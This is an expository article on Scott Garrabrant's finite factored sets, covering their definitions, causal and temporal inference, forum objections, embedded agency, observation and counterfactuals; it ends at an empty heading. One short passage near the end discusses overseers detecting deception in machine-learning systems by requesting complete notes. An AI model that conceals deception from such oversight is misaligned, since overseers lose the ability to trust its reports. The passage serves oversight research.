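# Scott Garrabrant's "Finite Factored Sets: Applications": Causal Inference, Embedded Agency and Abstraction

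## Causal graphs and the factored sets that Garrabrant proposed in 2021

A finite factored set is a finite collection of possible worlds together with a way of writing that collection as a product, much as coordinates turn the points of a grid into pairs of numbers. Scott Garrabrant, then a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, introduced the idea in May 2021 as a foundation for a theory of time and cause. He offered it as an alternative to causal graphs, the diagrams of arrows that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. He set out the mathematics in a talk, a paper and a series of blog posts. The series ended in August 2021 with "Finite Factored Sets: Applications", a speculative list of uses: inferring causes from data, modelling agents that are part of the world they act on, making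 sense of counterfactuals, and judging when a simplified description is a good one. The post relies on a handful of definitions. Most are short, but one, conditional history, is very hard to understand without an example.

### Agents inside the world they model

Garrabrant trained in combinatorics and came to causality through decision theory. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey he wrote with Abram Demski, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching pixels, and he can hold the whole game in his head without having to think about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent who lives in the real world. She has no clean channels for input and output, is smaller than the world she has to model, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Because she cannot hold the whole world in her head, she has to work with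 coarse models of it. One of the survey's open problems is how an agent could keep several models of one world at different levels of detail and move between them.

Coarse models matter for causality because an agent chooses its actions by forecasting their consequences. The consequences therefore seem to cause the choice, and the choice certainly causes the consequences, so a causal graph with one node for "consequences" has a loop. Garrabrant's essay *Saving Time* (MIRI, 2021) proposes removing the loop by splitting that node into two variables. The coarse version of the consequences, which is the one in the agent's model, comes before the choice, and the fully detailed version comes after it.

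Causal graphs cannot easily place a rough version of a variable upstream of the detailed version. The rough version is a function of the detailed one, so an arrow that follows the function runs from detailed to rough, which is backwards. If the graph has a path from rough to detailed instead, anyone can still add a second copy of the rough variable, computed from the detailed one. The two copies always agree, so there is no way to tell which of them belongs upstream.

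In Filan (2021), *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, the interviewer questioned whether an agent's forecast is really a function of what happens, since forecasts can be wrong. Garrabrant granted the point but replied that two calculators count as deterministically related in any high-level model, even if the hardware can fail. He added that determinism might not be his real disagreement with Pearl. He called the deeper disagreement variable non-realism, the view that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. If X and X′ are perfect copies, it therefore makes no sense to ask which of them influences Y. Much of what follows, including the oddest results, comes from this view.

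### What Pearl's method needs

Pearl's method can recover the direction of causation from correlations, without experiments. Pearl (2013), in *A Theory of Inferred Causation*, dates the first workable versions to the mid-1980s. The investigator begins with a list of variables and supposes that arrows from cause to effect connect them into a directed graph with no cycles. The d-separation rule then gives the independences that the graph implies. A known variable blocks any path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head there. A variable where two arrows meet head to head blocks the path unless it, or something downstream of it, is known. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the known ones. Inferring the graph from data also requires an assumption called faithfulness, which holds that every independence in the data comes from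 the graph and not from numbers that happen to cancel.

Rain and a sprinkler can both wet a pavement. If they vary independently, each correlates with the pavement being wet, but among cases where the pavement is wet they also correlate with each other, because the absence of rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* shows in general terms that, if there are no hidden common causes, only one graph fits this pattern, with arrows from both rain and sprinkler to the pavement. But if two variables are correlated and become independent once a third is known, three graphs fit equally well, so the pattern doesn't determine the direction of the arrows.

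All of this assumes a list of variables, and a bad list can lead to wrong conclusions. If X, Y and Z are independent quantities and an investigator measures only X + Y and Y + Z, the two sums correlate although neither causes the other. Similarly, a common cause may no longer account for the correlation between its effects if the investigator records it only as "high" or "low". In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant argues that much of what people credit to the statistics comes from the choice of variables. An investigator could instead include every variable that can be defined on the set of possible outcomes, but many of these are functions of one another, and the tools in the early chapters of Pearl's book cannot infer causal direction among such variables without data from interventions.

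### Worlds as products

Garrabrant starts with a set S of possible worlds and counts every partition of S as a variable. A partition divides the worlds into non-overlapping parts, and each part is one value of the variable. In the talk transcribed as MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, he suggests thinking of a partition as a question about a hidden world, with the parts as its possible answers. One partition is coarser than another if the answer to the finer question always determines the answer to the coarser one. A coarser version of a variable is therefore also a partition, and counts as a variable in the same way as the original.

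The structure that replaces Pearl's graph is a factorization: a set of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one world. Factors must have more than one part. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} is the smallest with more than one factorization, and it has four:

- small or large ({0, 1}, {2, 3}) together with even or odd ({0, 2}, {1, 3})
- small or large together with outer or inner ({0, 3}, {1, 2})
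- even or odd together with outer or inner
- a single factor that puts each number in a part of its own

"Small" and "odd" together leave only the number 1, and every other pair of answers also leaves exactly one number. The three two-way splits together don't form a factorization, because no number is small, even and inner. The sizes of the factors multiply to the size of the set, so a set with a prime number of elements has only the factorization with a single factor. For other sizes the count grows quickly, from 61 factorizations for six elements to 1,681 for eight. Garrabrant was surprised to find the sequence of counts missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and added it.

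In binary, the four numbers are 00, 01, 10 and 11, which can be read as the results of two coin tosses. The first coin determines whether a number is small or large, the second determines whether it is even or odd, and whether the coins match determines whether it is outer or inner. A finite factored set F = (S, B) is a finite set S with one chosen factorization B. For the coins, the natural choice is B = {first coin, second coin}.

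Garrabrant told Filan that he mostly thinks of factors as independent sources of randomness, so they do not play the role of Pearl's nodes. If Y depends partly on X, then X and Y cannot both be factors. One factor supplies whatever went into X, and another supplies the extra randomness that went into Y. For readers who already know causal graphs, the quickest explanation is probably the one the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in a comment on the forum version of the talk, Garrabrant (2021), *Finite Factored Sets*. A causal graph with N nodes is a model with 2N variables, since each node comes with a noise variable and is a function of that noise and its parents. Garrabrant keeps the independent noise, drops the graph, and lets the observed variables be any functions of the noise.

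### History, orthogonality and "before"

The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The first coin has the history {first coin}. The variable for whether the coins match has the history {first coin, second coin}, because neither coin alone determines it. A constant has an empty history.

A smallest set of factors sufficient to compute X exists because the factors common to any two sufficient sets are themselves sufficient. Suppose C and D are both sufficient, and two worlds s and t agree on the factors that C and D share. The definition of a factorization guarantees that there is a hybrid world that matches s on C and t on every other factor. The hybrid agrees with s on all of C, so it has the same value of X as s. It also agrees with t on all of D, so it has the same value of X as t. Therefore s and t have the same value of X, which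 shows that the shared factors suffice. Finiteness also matters. For an infinite string of bits, any tail of the string suffices to tell whether it contains finitely many ones, but no bit belongs to every tail, so that question has no smallest sufficient set.

X and Y are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. X is before Y if X's history is contained in Y's, and strictly before if Y's history also includes other factors. So the two coins are orthogonal, and each is strictly before the variable for whether they match. If X is a coarser version of Y, then any factors that suffice to compute Y also suffice to compute X, so X is before Y, though not necessarily strictly. Garrabrant wanted this ordering for forecasts and consequences.

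In the talk, Garrabrant illustrates the definitions with the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that update at each step according to their neighbours. The factors are the cells of the initial board. A cell's history is a block of nine initial cells after one step, twenty-five after two, and so on, like the past light cone of an event in physics. One cell is before another if its block lies inside the other's, and two cells are orthogonal if their blocks do not overlap.

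The ordering depends on the chosen factorization. If the factors are instead the first coin and whether the two coins match, these factors are orthogonal, and the second coin is derived from them and comes after both. Garrabrant uses this possibility to infer time from only two bits.

It is open to dispute whether "before" is the right word for this relation. Under the forum post, the commenter cousin_it imagined that Bob looks into ten envelopes and then tells Alice what three of them contain. By the definition, Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's, although she got it from him. cousin_it thought this looked less like causation than like depending on fewer basic facts. Christiano agreed that "causal" was not quite right, but partly defended the ordering. If Alice could mishear in any possible world, her knowledge has a factor of its own and the ordering disappears. If she cannot, nobody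 could change what she knows without changing the contents of the envelopes. Garrabrant said that this was partly why he spoke of time rather than causality. Asked what a scientist could conclude from such a "before", he admitted he had no great answer, "which isn't a great sign". He offered several partial answers, including that a reasoner is more likely to know X without Y than Y without X. The definition captures a real ordering of information, but it agrees with clock time in the Game of Life in good part because the initial board was chosen as the factorization.

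### Conditional history and the matching coins

Pearl's method relies on conditional independence, so the new framework needs a conditional version of history. For an event E, meaning a set of worlds, the history of X given E is the smallest set H of factors that meets two conditions. First, any two worlds in E that agree on every factor in H must also agree on X. Second, combining the factors in H from one world in E with the remaining factors from another must always produce a world in E.

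If we toss the two coins and learn that they match, there are four candidates for the history of the first coin given E = {00, 11}.

| Candidate H | Agreement test | Hybrid test |
|---|---|---|
| no factors | fails: 00 and 11 differ on the first coin | passes |
| first coin | passes | fails: 00 and 11 combine into 01 |
| second coin | passes | fails: 00 and 11 combine into 10 |
| both coins | passes | passes |

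Only the full set qualifies, so the first coin's history given E contains both factors. By symmetry, so does the second coin's. The histories therefore overlap, and the coins are not orthogonal given that they match. This is correct, because anyone who knows the coins match can infer one from the other. As in the rain-and-sprinkler example, two unrelated things become related once their joint effect is known.

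Without the hybrid test, the definition fails. Either coin alone would satisfy the rest of the definition, because within E each coin determines the other. But the two candidates share no factors, and the empty set does not satisfy it, so there would be no smallest set to call the history. Making each coin its own history would not fix this, because the two histories would be disjoint and the coins would count as orthogonal despite being perfectly correlated. In the talk, Garrabrant offered no intuition for the hybrid test and justified it by its consequences. His paper, however, explains that the test ensures that conditioning on E does not entangle factors in H with factors outside it. Learning that the coins match ties them together, and a conditional history must include all of the factors that are tied together or none of them.

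X and Y are orthogonal given a third variable Z if they are orthogonal given each value of Z. Conditioning can remove a connection between variables, as when two Game of Life cells whose blocks overlap become orthogonal once the cells in the overlap are known. X is orthogonal to itself given Y exactly when X is a function of Y, so the framework can represent deterministic relationships, which Pearl has to exclude in his early chapters.

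### The fundamental theorem

Nothing so far involves probability. The link comes from distributions that treat the factors as independent, so that the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its parts, one from each factor. Garrabrant proved that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every such distribution and for all values x, y and z,

P(x and z) · P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) · P(z).

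This equation expresses conditional independence in a form that avoids division by zero. The theorem has the same role here as the corresponding result about d-separation has in Pearl's framework.

The proof turns events into polynomials. For two coins, the symbols a₀ and a₁ stand for the results of the first, and b₀ and b₁ for the results of the second. A world is the product of its symbols, and an event is the sum of its worlds. The set of all worlds becomes (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁), which has one factor per coin. The event that the coins match becomes a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, which doesn't factor because the event ties the two coins together. Replacing each symbol with the probability of its result gives the probability of the event.

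If the equation above holds in every permitted distribution, the corresponding polynomials agree for all positive inputs and are therefore identical. Garrabrant then uses the fact that a polynomial breaks into irreducible pieces in only one way. If the histories of X and Y given z shared a factor, the irreducible piece of z's polynomial containing that factor would have to divide the polynomial of "x and z" for every x, or that of "y and z" for every y. Either way, one of the two variables could be computed within z without the shared factor, which contradicts the factor being in that variable's history. For the matching coins, the identity would require a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ to equal a₁b₁, which is false. Garrabrant recalls that the original proof ran to about eight pages; a 2024 restatement of the framework has a shorter one.

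Data come from only one distribution, so an independence found in them may not hold in every distribution, as orthogonality requires. With two fair coins, for example, the first coin is independent of whether the coins match, because the chance of a match is one half either way. Yet the two variables' histories overlap, so they are not orthogonal. If the second coin instead lands 1 with probability 0.6, the chance of a match is 0.6 when the first coin shows 1 and 0.4 when it shows 0. Inferring orthogonality from data therefore requires assuming that the probabilities are in general position, free of special values like the exact half that produce accidental independences. Faithfulness is the same kind of assumption. Garrabrant conceded to Filan that a reasoner who treats unknown possibilities as equally likely gets exact halves and quarters. The assumption therefore looks safer for measured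 frequencies than for a reasoner's own probabilities.

### Models with hidden structure

An observer may not be able to distinguish all the underlying worlds. Suppose an observer learns only how many of the two coins landed 1. The observable worlds are then 0, 1 and 2. A three-element set has only one factorization, which has a single factor, so factoring the observable worlds cannot yield the two coins as separate factors.

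Garrabrant therefore factors a set of hidden worlds instead of the observable set. His factored set model consists of a finite factored set and a function f from its elements to the observable worlds. For the counted coins, the hidden worlds are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and f sends both 01 and 10 to the count of 1. Through f, each observable variable defines a partition of the hidden worlds, and that partition has a history. The function may send several hidden worlds to the same observable world, as it does here, and some observable worlds may have no hidden world mapped to them.

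A factored set can also represent noise. In one of Garrabrant's examples, the observable worlds are the eight strings of three bits, and the underlying model has twelve elements. Two of its factors generate the first two bits. The third factor has three values, which set the third bit to 0, set it to 1, or copy the second bit. The third bit therefore follows the second imperfectly, and errors in one direction can be more common than errors in the other. A two-valued factor that only copied or flipped the second bit would make both errors equally likely.

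Evidence never determines a unique model, because anyone can enlarge a model by adding a factor that f then discards. Garrabrant therefore infers that X is before Y only when X is strictly before Y in every model that fits the evidence.

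## What the August 2021 post claims about inferring cause and time

Garrabrant published "Finite Factored Sets: Applications" on 31 August 2021, and the same text is section 7 of his September paper. The post has three parts, on inference, infinity and embedded agency. He warns at the start that some of these avenues will very likely be dead ends and that some of his claims may not hold up. The inference part is the best supported, because it builds on two examples he had already worked out in full.

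### Two complaints about Pearl

Garrabrant's first complaint is that Pearl's theory starts with data already divided into variables and does not spell out what that division assumes. In the talk MIRI published in May, he called this "kind of cheating". The paper's example is a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons carefully from the wrong variables. A commenter on the talk asked for a case like Pearl's example of smoking, tar and cancer. Garrabrant replied by asking what would happen if the investigator had instead recorded how much bad stuff was in the body and the ratio of tar to cancer. The choice of variables affects which graph results, and no observation can settle which variables to use.

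His second complaint is that Pearl's inference works badly when some variables are functions of others. Suppose X and V together determine Y, and Z is a noisy reading of Y. The natural graph has arrows from X and V to Y and from Y to Z. Anyone who knows X and V already knows Y, so in the data Y and Z are independent given X and V. But an arrow joins Y directly to Z, and d-separation never counts directly joined variables as independent. The data therefore contain an independence that the graph does not imply, which violates faithfulness. (The 2024 restatement of the framework makes the same point: when some variables are functions of others, there is generally no causal graph that both fits the data and satisfies faithfulness.)

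Garrabrant addresses both complaints with a method that can take every definable variable at once. He acknowledges that Pearl's method can sometimes infer an ordering that factored sets cannot, because the list of variables supplies extra information.

### An ordering from two bits

Let X be 1 with probability 0.3 and let V, independently, be 1 with probability 0.2. Let Y be X XOR V, which is 1 when X and V differ and 0 when they agree. An investigator who records only X and Y finds these probabilities:

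| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| X = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

X and Y are correlated, since Y is 1 in 80% of the cases where X is 1 and in 20% of the others. A graph with an arrow from X to Y reproduces the table exactly. So does one with the arrow reversed, in which X is 1 in about 63% of the cases where Y is 1 and in about 10% of the others. A hidden common cause could also produce the table. With only these two variables, Pearl's method has no other independence to test.

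Garrabrant treats the table as four possible worlds and forgets which variables it came with. There are fifteen ways to partition four worlds, and one of the partitions separates the worlds where X and Y agree from those where they differ. That partition is V, which the investigator never measured. V is 1 in 0.14/0.70 of the cases where X is 0 and in 0.06/0.30 of the cases where X is 1. Both fractions are 20%, so X and V are independent. If the probabilities are in general position, X and V are also orthogonal, so their histories share no factor in any model that fits the data. V's history also has at least one factor, because V varies. These two facts are enough to put X before Y:

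1. Y and V together determine X. Factors that suffice for both Y and V therefore suffice for X, so h(X) lies inside the union of h(Y) and h(V).
2. Since h(X) shares nothing with h(V), all of h(X) lies inside h(Y), and X is before Y.
3. X and Y together determine V, so the same argument with X and V exchanged puts h(V) inside h(Y).
4. Some factor therefore belongs to h(V) and h(Y) but not to h(X), and X is strictly before Y.

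The argument assumes nothing about the number of factors or hidden worlds, so it applies to every model that fits the data. More facts about the data can only rule out models, so they cannot undo the conclusion. The reverse ordering is not supported, because Y and V are not independent. V is 1 in about 37% of the cases where Y is 1 and in about 10% of the others.

An investigator who had added V to Pearl's list would have found the same arrows, since X, V and Y follow the pattern of rain, sprinkler and wet pavement. A commenter called acgt made a similar point, asking what the factorization added when the third variable could only be downstream of the other two. Garrabrant answered that his method doesn't need an account of where the variables came from and works with coarse versions of them. In this example, the advantage is that the investigator doesn't have to think of V.

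Garrabrant's second example adds Z, a noisy reading of Y. Z correlates with X and with V but is independent of each once Y is known. Every model then puts X before Y and Y before Z. Knowing Y makes all the factors behind X and V dependent on one another, so whatever still varies in Z must come from other factors. Z still depends on some factor behind X, but only through Y, so anything that can change Y can also change Z. Garrabrant proved both orderings by hand, and he did not know whether a computer could always decide if an ordering follows from a given set of independences.

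In Christiano's restatement of the framework in terms of independent noise, Y comes after X if Y depends on all the noise that X depends on and on some more. In an ordinary causal graph, this gives the usual order of ancestors and descendants. He also considered allowing deterministic nodes in Pearl's graphs. The two frameworks would then cover the same distributions, but every observation might be a function of unconnected noise, with no causal arrows between observed variables, so many of Pearl's definitions would have little to apply to. Christiano was inclined to accept Garrabrant's version unless somebody found a case where its definitions felt wrong.

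### Height, age and cars

Vladimir Slepnev, who comments as cousin_it, proposed one. Let X be whether a person is above the median height and Y whether the person is above the median age, so each has probability one half. Suppose that 40% of people are above both medians, 40% are above neither, and 10% fall into each mixed group. X and Y then differ for 20% of tall people and for 20% of short people, so X is independent of X XOR Y, and the rule puts height before age. But the same calculation starting from Y puts age before height. This happens however strong the correlation is, because splitting at the medians always makes the two mixed groups the same size.

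Garrabrant replied that the framework, like Pearl's, is about probabilities in general position, and an exact half is not. Here V would have to be orthogonal to both X and Y while being a function of the two, which would leave V with an empty history even though it varies. No model fits, so testing both independences reveals a contradiction, but an investigator who tests only the first infers a false ordering.

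He also sketched a fix, which he described more fully to Filan. A model would consist of a factored set and a group of symmetries, some exchanging the parts of a factor and others exchanging whole factors. A fair coin would then be a factor with interchangeable sides, and repeated trials would be interchangeable factors. But independences would come from the symmetries as well as the factors, and the fundamental theorem covers only those that come from the factors.

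The method fails only when the probabilities satisfy particular equations, so general position excludes less than Filan feared. Filan worried that it rules out far more than fair coins. A computer can output only countably many probabilities, a vanishing share of the real numbers, so the assumption seems to exclude everything a machine could report. But a machine can output 0.3 and 0.2, and the table above contains no accidental independences.

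Slepnev's other objection is harder to answer. Let X be whether a person has a car on Monday and Y whether they have one on Tuesday, and suppose that people without cars acquire them more often than owners lose them. Then X is not independent of X XOR Y, so the rule gives no ordering, although Monday comes first. Slepnev concluded that the rule also depends on a coincidence. It does require the quite specific condition that Y be a copy of X in which errors are equally common in both directions. Garrabrant answered that independence implies the ordering, but not the reverse.

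Slepnev then asked which real situations have the required pattern. Three binary variables with no constraints have no independences. If two are independent and the third is their XOR, the method works, but it stops working if some of the probabilities are also one half. Garrabrant replied that "general position" is always relative to a kind of structure, whether a graph, a factored set or a factored set with symmetries. This clarifies the term but doesn't help a scientist predict where error rates will be equal. The two-bit example proves that two variables can be enough to infer an ordering, but gives little idea of how often they will be.

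### What a variable is

In reversible physics the final state determines the initial state, so Slepnev asked why the final state would not make an equally good set of factors. Garrabrant offered a toy universe of two cells. At each step the first cell stays the same and the second becomes the XOR of the two. If the cells start with independent values X and V, after one step they hold X and Y, with the correlations in the table. Data on the cells therefore support taking the factors from the starting state, unless all the probabilities are one half. After another step, the second cell holds V again. Garrabrant thought that later independent events like this one merely represent the state at time zero.

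On this view the cell at step two and the cell at step zero are the same variable, because they carry the same information. Slepnev found a stranger consequence in an example where Alice looks into three ordinary envelopes and a special fourth one. She tells Bob only what was in the ordinary ones, and Bob then opens seven more ordinary envelopes. Alice's knowledge is not before Bob's, because Bob doesn't know what was in the special envelope. If she later forgets what was in it, and everyone could have predicted that she would, her knowledge becomes strictly before Bob's. Slepnev remarked that Alice seems to have travelled back in time by forgetting something that never affected Bob.

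Garrabrant accepted that the ordering differs from physical time here. Alice's memory after forgetting is a coarser variable than her memory before, and a coarser variable can come at a different point in the order. This follows from his variable non-realism, which he considered his largest disagreement with Pearl. Pearl's arrows show which variable responds to which, so an arrow can run from X to Y while an exact copy of X has no influence on Y. Garrabrant conceded to another commenter that structural equation models, which write each variable as a function of its causes, contain structure he ignores.

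An engineer with two gauges that always agree may well want to know which one controls the valve, and Pearl's framework can represent the answer. Garrabrant could reply, much as Christiano defends the envelopes, that if somebody could disconnect one gauge, there are possible worlds in which the gauges differ, and the model should have included them. That seems right, but it means a modeller who no longer has to choose variables must still choose carefully which worlds to distinguish.

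### Number, colour and grue

If variables are only information, the ordering can also apply to concepts. Garrabrant imagines a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with number and colour varying independently. Someone could instead describe it with two words the philosopher Nelson Goodman coined for a puzzle about induction. A symbol is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer colour to grueness, because number and colour determine whether a symbol is grue, and number and grueness determine its colour.

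The probabilities can distinguish colour from grue. If X is the number and V is 1 for green, then Y is 1 exactly when the symbol is grue, and the table applies unchanged. Someone who thinks in terms of number and grue finds that the two are correlated, but that their XOR, which is colour, is independent of number. By the proof above, number and colour both come strictly before grue. Garrabrant reads "before" here as "more primitive". He hopes to challenge the claim that nothing objective separates blue from grue, as Pearl challenged the saying that correlation does not imply causation.

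The conclusion again assumes that the probabilities contain no coincidences. If 0 and 1 are equally common, grueness is also evenly split and is independent of colour, so number and grueness become interchangeable.

Garrabrant suggested to Filan that people who study neural networks may be like someone who thinks in terms of grue. Individual neurons may mix the quantities the network really computes with, and a statistical test for primitive concepts could help separate them. Filan objected that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the concepts a system actually uses. Garrabrant did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics to networks directly. He offered it as a proof of concept, and it addresses only the problem of finding good concepts.

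### Equations in place of independences

Garrabrant also suggests that the probabilities might reveal time when there are no independences. A model with n two-valued factors has n free parameters, one probability per factor. An arbitrary distribution over k observable worlds has k − 1, because the probabilities must sum to 1. If k is greater than n + 1, the model cannot produce most distributions, and the ones it can produce lie on a lower-dimensional surface whose shape carries information about the factors.

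Three independent coins with unknown biases give a small example. Suppose an observer learns how many coins landed 1 and, if exactly one did, whether it was the first coin. There are five observable worlds, so an arbitrary distribution has four free numbers, but the coins supply only three. Let p₀, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of no ones, two ones and three ones. Let f be the probability that only the first coin landed 1, and g the probability that exactly one of the other two did and the first did not. Whatever the biases,

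p₂/p₀ = (f · g)/p₀² + p₃/f.

Apart from trivial cases, no two variables defined on these five worlds are orthogonal, even after conditioning on a third, so a search for independences would generally find nothing even though the equation holds. Garrabrant's post gives no procedure for inferring an ordering from such an equation, and other models might also satisfy it. With real data, an investigator would also need precise frequencies to tell whether the equation held.

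Garrabrant proposes a related extension for filtered data, such as survey results that leave out people who did not reply. The function f would then map only some hidden worlds to observable ones. This admits more models, so fewer orderings would hold in all of them.

### Causes among mathematical facts

Garrabrant's work on causal inference goes back to logical induction, which he and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. One of the first uses they considered was logical causality, which would describe how mathematical facts depend on one another. An agent that reasons about its own program could use those dependencies to work out what would follow if the program returned a different answer.

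They first thought of applying Pearl's method to the probabilities. Garrabrant now thinks this was doomed, because logical statements are full of deterministic relationships. For instance, whether "A and B" is true depends only on whether A is true and whether B is true. Factored sets allow such relationships, and he considers them much closer to what the problem needs, though "still far from ready".

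The even split is again the obstacle. Let A be the statement that one remote digit of π is even, and B the statement that another is even. A reasoner that cannot compute the digits will give each of the four combinations of truth values a probability of about one quarter. A is then independent of B, and also of whether A and B have the same truth value. But A is not independent of those two facts together, because they determine whether A is true.

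Orthogonality cannot behave like this, because the history of a pair of variables is the union of their histories. A variable that shares no factor with either member of the pair therefore shares none with the pair. So no factored set model has orthogonalities that match all the independences in a uniform distribution over four worlds. A user of logical induction can't dismiss such distributions as rare accidents either, because Garrabrant expects probabilities of about one quarter to turn up many times. He told Filan that, of the extensions he had listed, he was most likely to work on factored sets with symmetries himself.

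## What the post proposes for agents that are part of their world

In the last part of the post, a modeller writes down the factors rather than inferring them from data, and then checks which histories overlap. Someone else might draw a causal graph of the agent and its surroundings instead. Garrabrant told Filan that he planned to use the framework mostly in this way and to work very little with probability. Two partitions recur in these models. A represents the agent's choice, with one part for each option, and W describes the world in enough detail to cover everything the agent cares about.

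### What an agent may take for granted

Emmy, the embedded agent from the 2019 survey, has no clean input channel, so a theory of such agents cannot define seeing as the arrival of a signal. Garrabrant defines it by what the agent can safely assume. A observes an event E, relative to W, if two conditions hold:

1. A is orthogonal to whether E holds, so the choice cannot affect E.
2. Within the worlds where E fails, A is orthogonal to W, so there the choice affects nothing the agent cares about.

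An agent that meets both conditions can reason as if E were true, because if E is false, the choice makes no difference that matters to the agent.

Two thought experiments each violate one condition. Both involve Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices very well. Garrabrant takes the first from Gary Drescher, and Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* gives the details. A person faces two transparent boxes and may take both or only Box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the person, on seeing it full, would take only Box B. Otherwise, Box B is empty.

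Anyone who sees a full Box B gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, but people who would do that rarely see a full one. If Omega is right 99% of the time, they average about $11,000, while people who would take only Box B average about $990,000. Let A be what the person would do on seeing a full box, and let E be the event that the box is full. Omega fills the box according to A, so the first condition fails, and the person does not observe the money in Garrabrant's sense, even though they can see it.

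The second comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks a person for $100. On heads, it gives them $10,000 only if it predicts that they would have paid on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Would refuse | $0 | $0 |

Being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs $100. Let E be the event that the coin lands tails. Choosing whether to pay cannot affect the coin, so the first condition holds. But if the coin lands heads, that choice determines whether the person gets $10,000, so the second condition fails.

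Both results hold whichever factorization the modeller chooses. In the first problem, the choice correlates with whether the box is full, and orthogonal variables never correlate. In the second, anyone who knows that the coin landed heads can work out the choice from the payoff. Within the worlds where it landed heads, the history of the choice therefore lies inside the history of the payoff. The history of the choice is not empty, because both choices are possible, so the two histories overlap.

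The second result does depend on W. Suppose the person cares only about what happens if the coin lands tails. Then W has the same value in every heads world, both conditions hold, and the person observes tails and can keep the $100. Two people can therefore both accept Garrabrant's definition and still disagree about the mugging because they disagree about W.

### Observing a coin

The definition extends from events to variables. A observes a variable X if A is orthogonal to X and splits into components, one for each value of X. Each component must have no effect on W when X takes a value other than the component's own.

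Suppose an agent raises one hand after a coin toss, and W records both the coin and the hand. First let the agent have only two options, left and right, with the choice and the coin as the two factors. A two-way choice cannot split into smaller components, so one component would have to be the whole choice. But the choice affects which hand goes up however the coin lands, so the agent does not observe the coin.

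Now suppose the agent chooses a hand for heads and a hand for tails, which gives it four policies, and each choice is a factor. If the coin lands tails, W depends only on the hand for tails, whose history does not contain the factor for heads. The same holds with heads and tails swapped, so this agent observes the coin.

Having four policies is not enough for the agent to observe the coin. If a single factor with four values supplies the whole policy, both components have that factor in their histories, and so does W, whichever way the coin lands. The agent then fails to observe the coin, although its options are the same. It would also fail if a general preference for the left hand influenced both choices. Real agents tend to use the same reasoning in different situations, so a modeller gets the expected answer only by treating the two choices as free and separate.

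Garrabrant's definition of observation concerns what an agent can safely assume, so it also allows an agent to observe an event without receiving any information. For example, an agent whose choice is orthogonal to everything it cares about observes every event beyond its control, including what is behind a closed door.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest

A counterfactual describes what would be different if some variable had another value. Changing a factor is simple, because its value can be replaced while the other factors stay as they are. For other variables, there may be several ways to make the change. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value determines every factor in its history.

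If the factors are two independent bits, X and V, and Y = X XOR V, then X's history contains only X, so X is counterfactable. Y's history contains both factors, and knowing Y does not determine either of them. When both bits are 0, flipping either one makes Y equal to 1, and the model contains no reason to prefer one flip to the other.

Sometimes the difference doesn't matter. A variable is counterfactable relative to W if, once its value is known, the factors in its history are orthogonal to W. Y is counterfactable relative to itself, because Y is constant once Y is known. It is not counterfactable relative to X, because if Y is 0 the bits match, and each bit's conditional history contains both factors, as with the matching coins. But Y is counterfactable relative to Z, the noisy reading of Y, because Z depends only on the noise once Y is known. Someone who cares only about Z can therefore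 ask what would have happened if Y had been 1 without deciding which bit would have changed.

In 2022 Garrabrant developed this into a general account of counterfactuals. He argued that events like "Y is 1" have artificially low resolution, so asking about them is like asking what would happen if you turned left or right. His remedy is to find a narrower event within the original that is counterfactable and depends on no additional factors, and ask about that instead.

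Garrabrant showed that two standard decision theories fit this pattern. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it is evidence for, and causal decision theory judges it by what it would cause. For example, the correlated X and Y from the earlier table could come from a causal graph with an arrow from X to Y. Garrabrant turns this graph into two factors. One sets X, and the other has four values: Y is always 0, is always 1, copies X, or reverses X. If somebody sets Y to 1, the evidential method picks at random among the settings of both factors that make Y equal to 1, weighted by their probabilities, and X comes out as 1 about 63% of the time. The causal method sets the second factor to "always 1" and leaves the probability that X is 1 at 30%.

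Garrabrant thinks both theories choose the narrower event badly. When two prisoners with similar minds must each decide whether to betray the other, some of a prisoner's reasoning also takes place in the other's head and some is private. How much is shared depends on how the prisoners think, and neither theory accounts for that. If all of an agent's options are already counterfactable, the theories don't need to choose a narrower event, and they recommend the same act. He proved this only for agents that choose before observing anything.

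One reader doubted that such options exist, because nearly everything that happened on Earth is in the history of a snowstorm in Vermont. A counterfactable version of "it snowed last night" might therefore have to describe almost the whole world. Garrabrant replied that an agent can condition on what has already happened, and that the remaining histories are much smaller once the prisoners are in separate cells. He added that an agent can settle for an event that is nearly counterfactable. Both replies are reasonable, but the second gives up the exactness that made the definition attractive, and he offered no measure of closeness.

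Garrabrant also applied the idea to overseeing machine-learning systems. An overseer would like a system's answer to include everything relevant that went into it, and he suggested asking the system for additional notes until the answer does. A reader pointed out that a complete record of the computation would meet this condition without showing the overseer which part revealed deception. Garrabrant agreed and said that the overseer's understanding of the output had to be complete, not just the output itself.

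### Forecast, decision and effects

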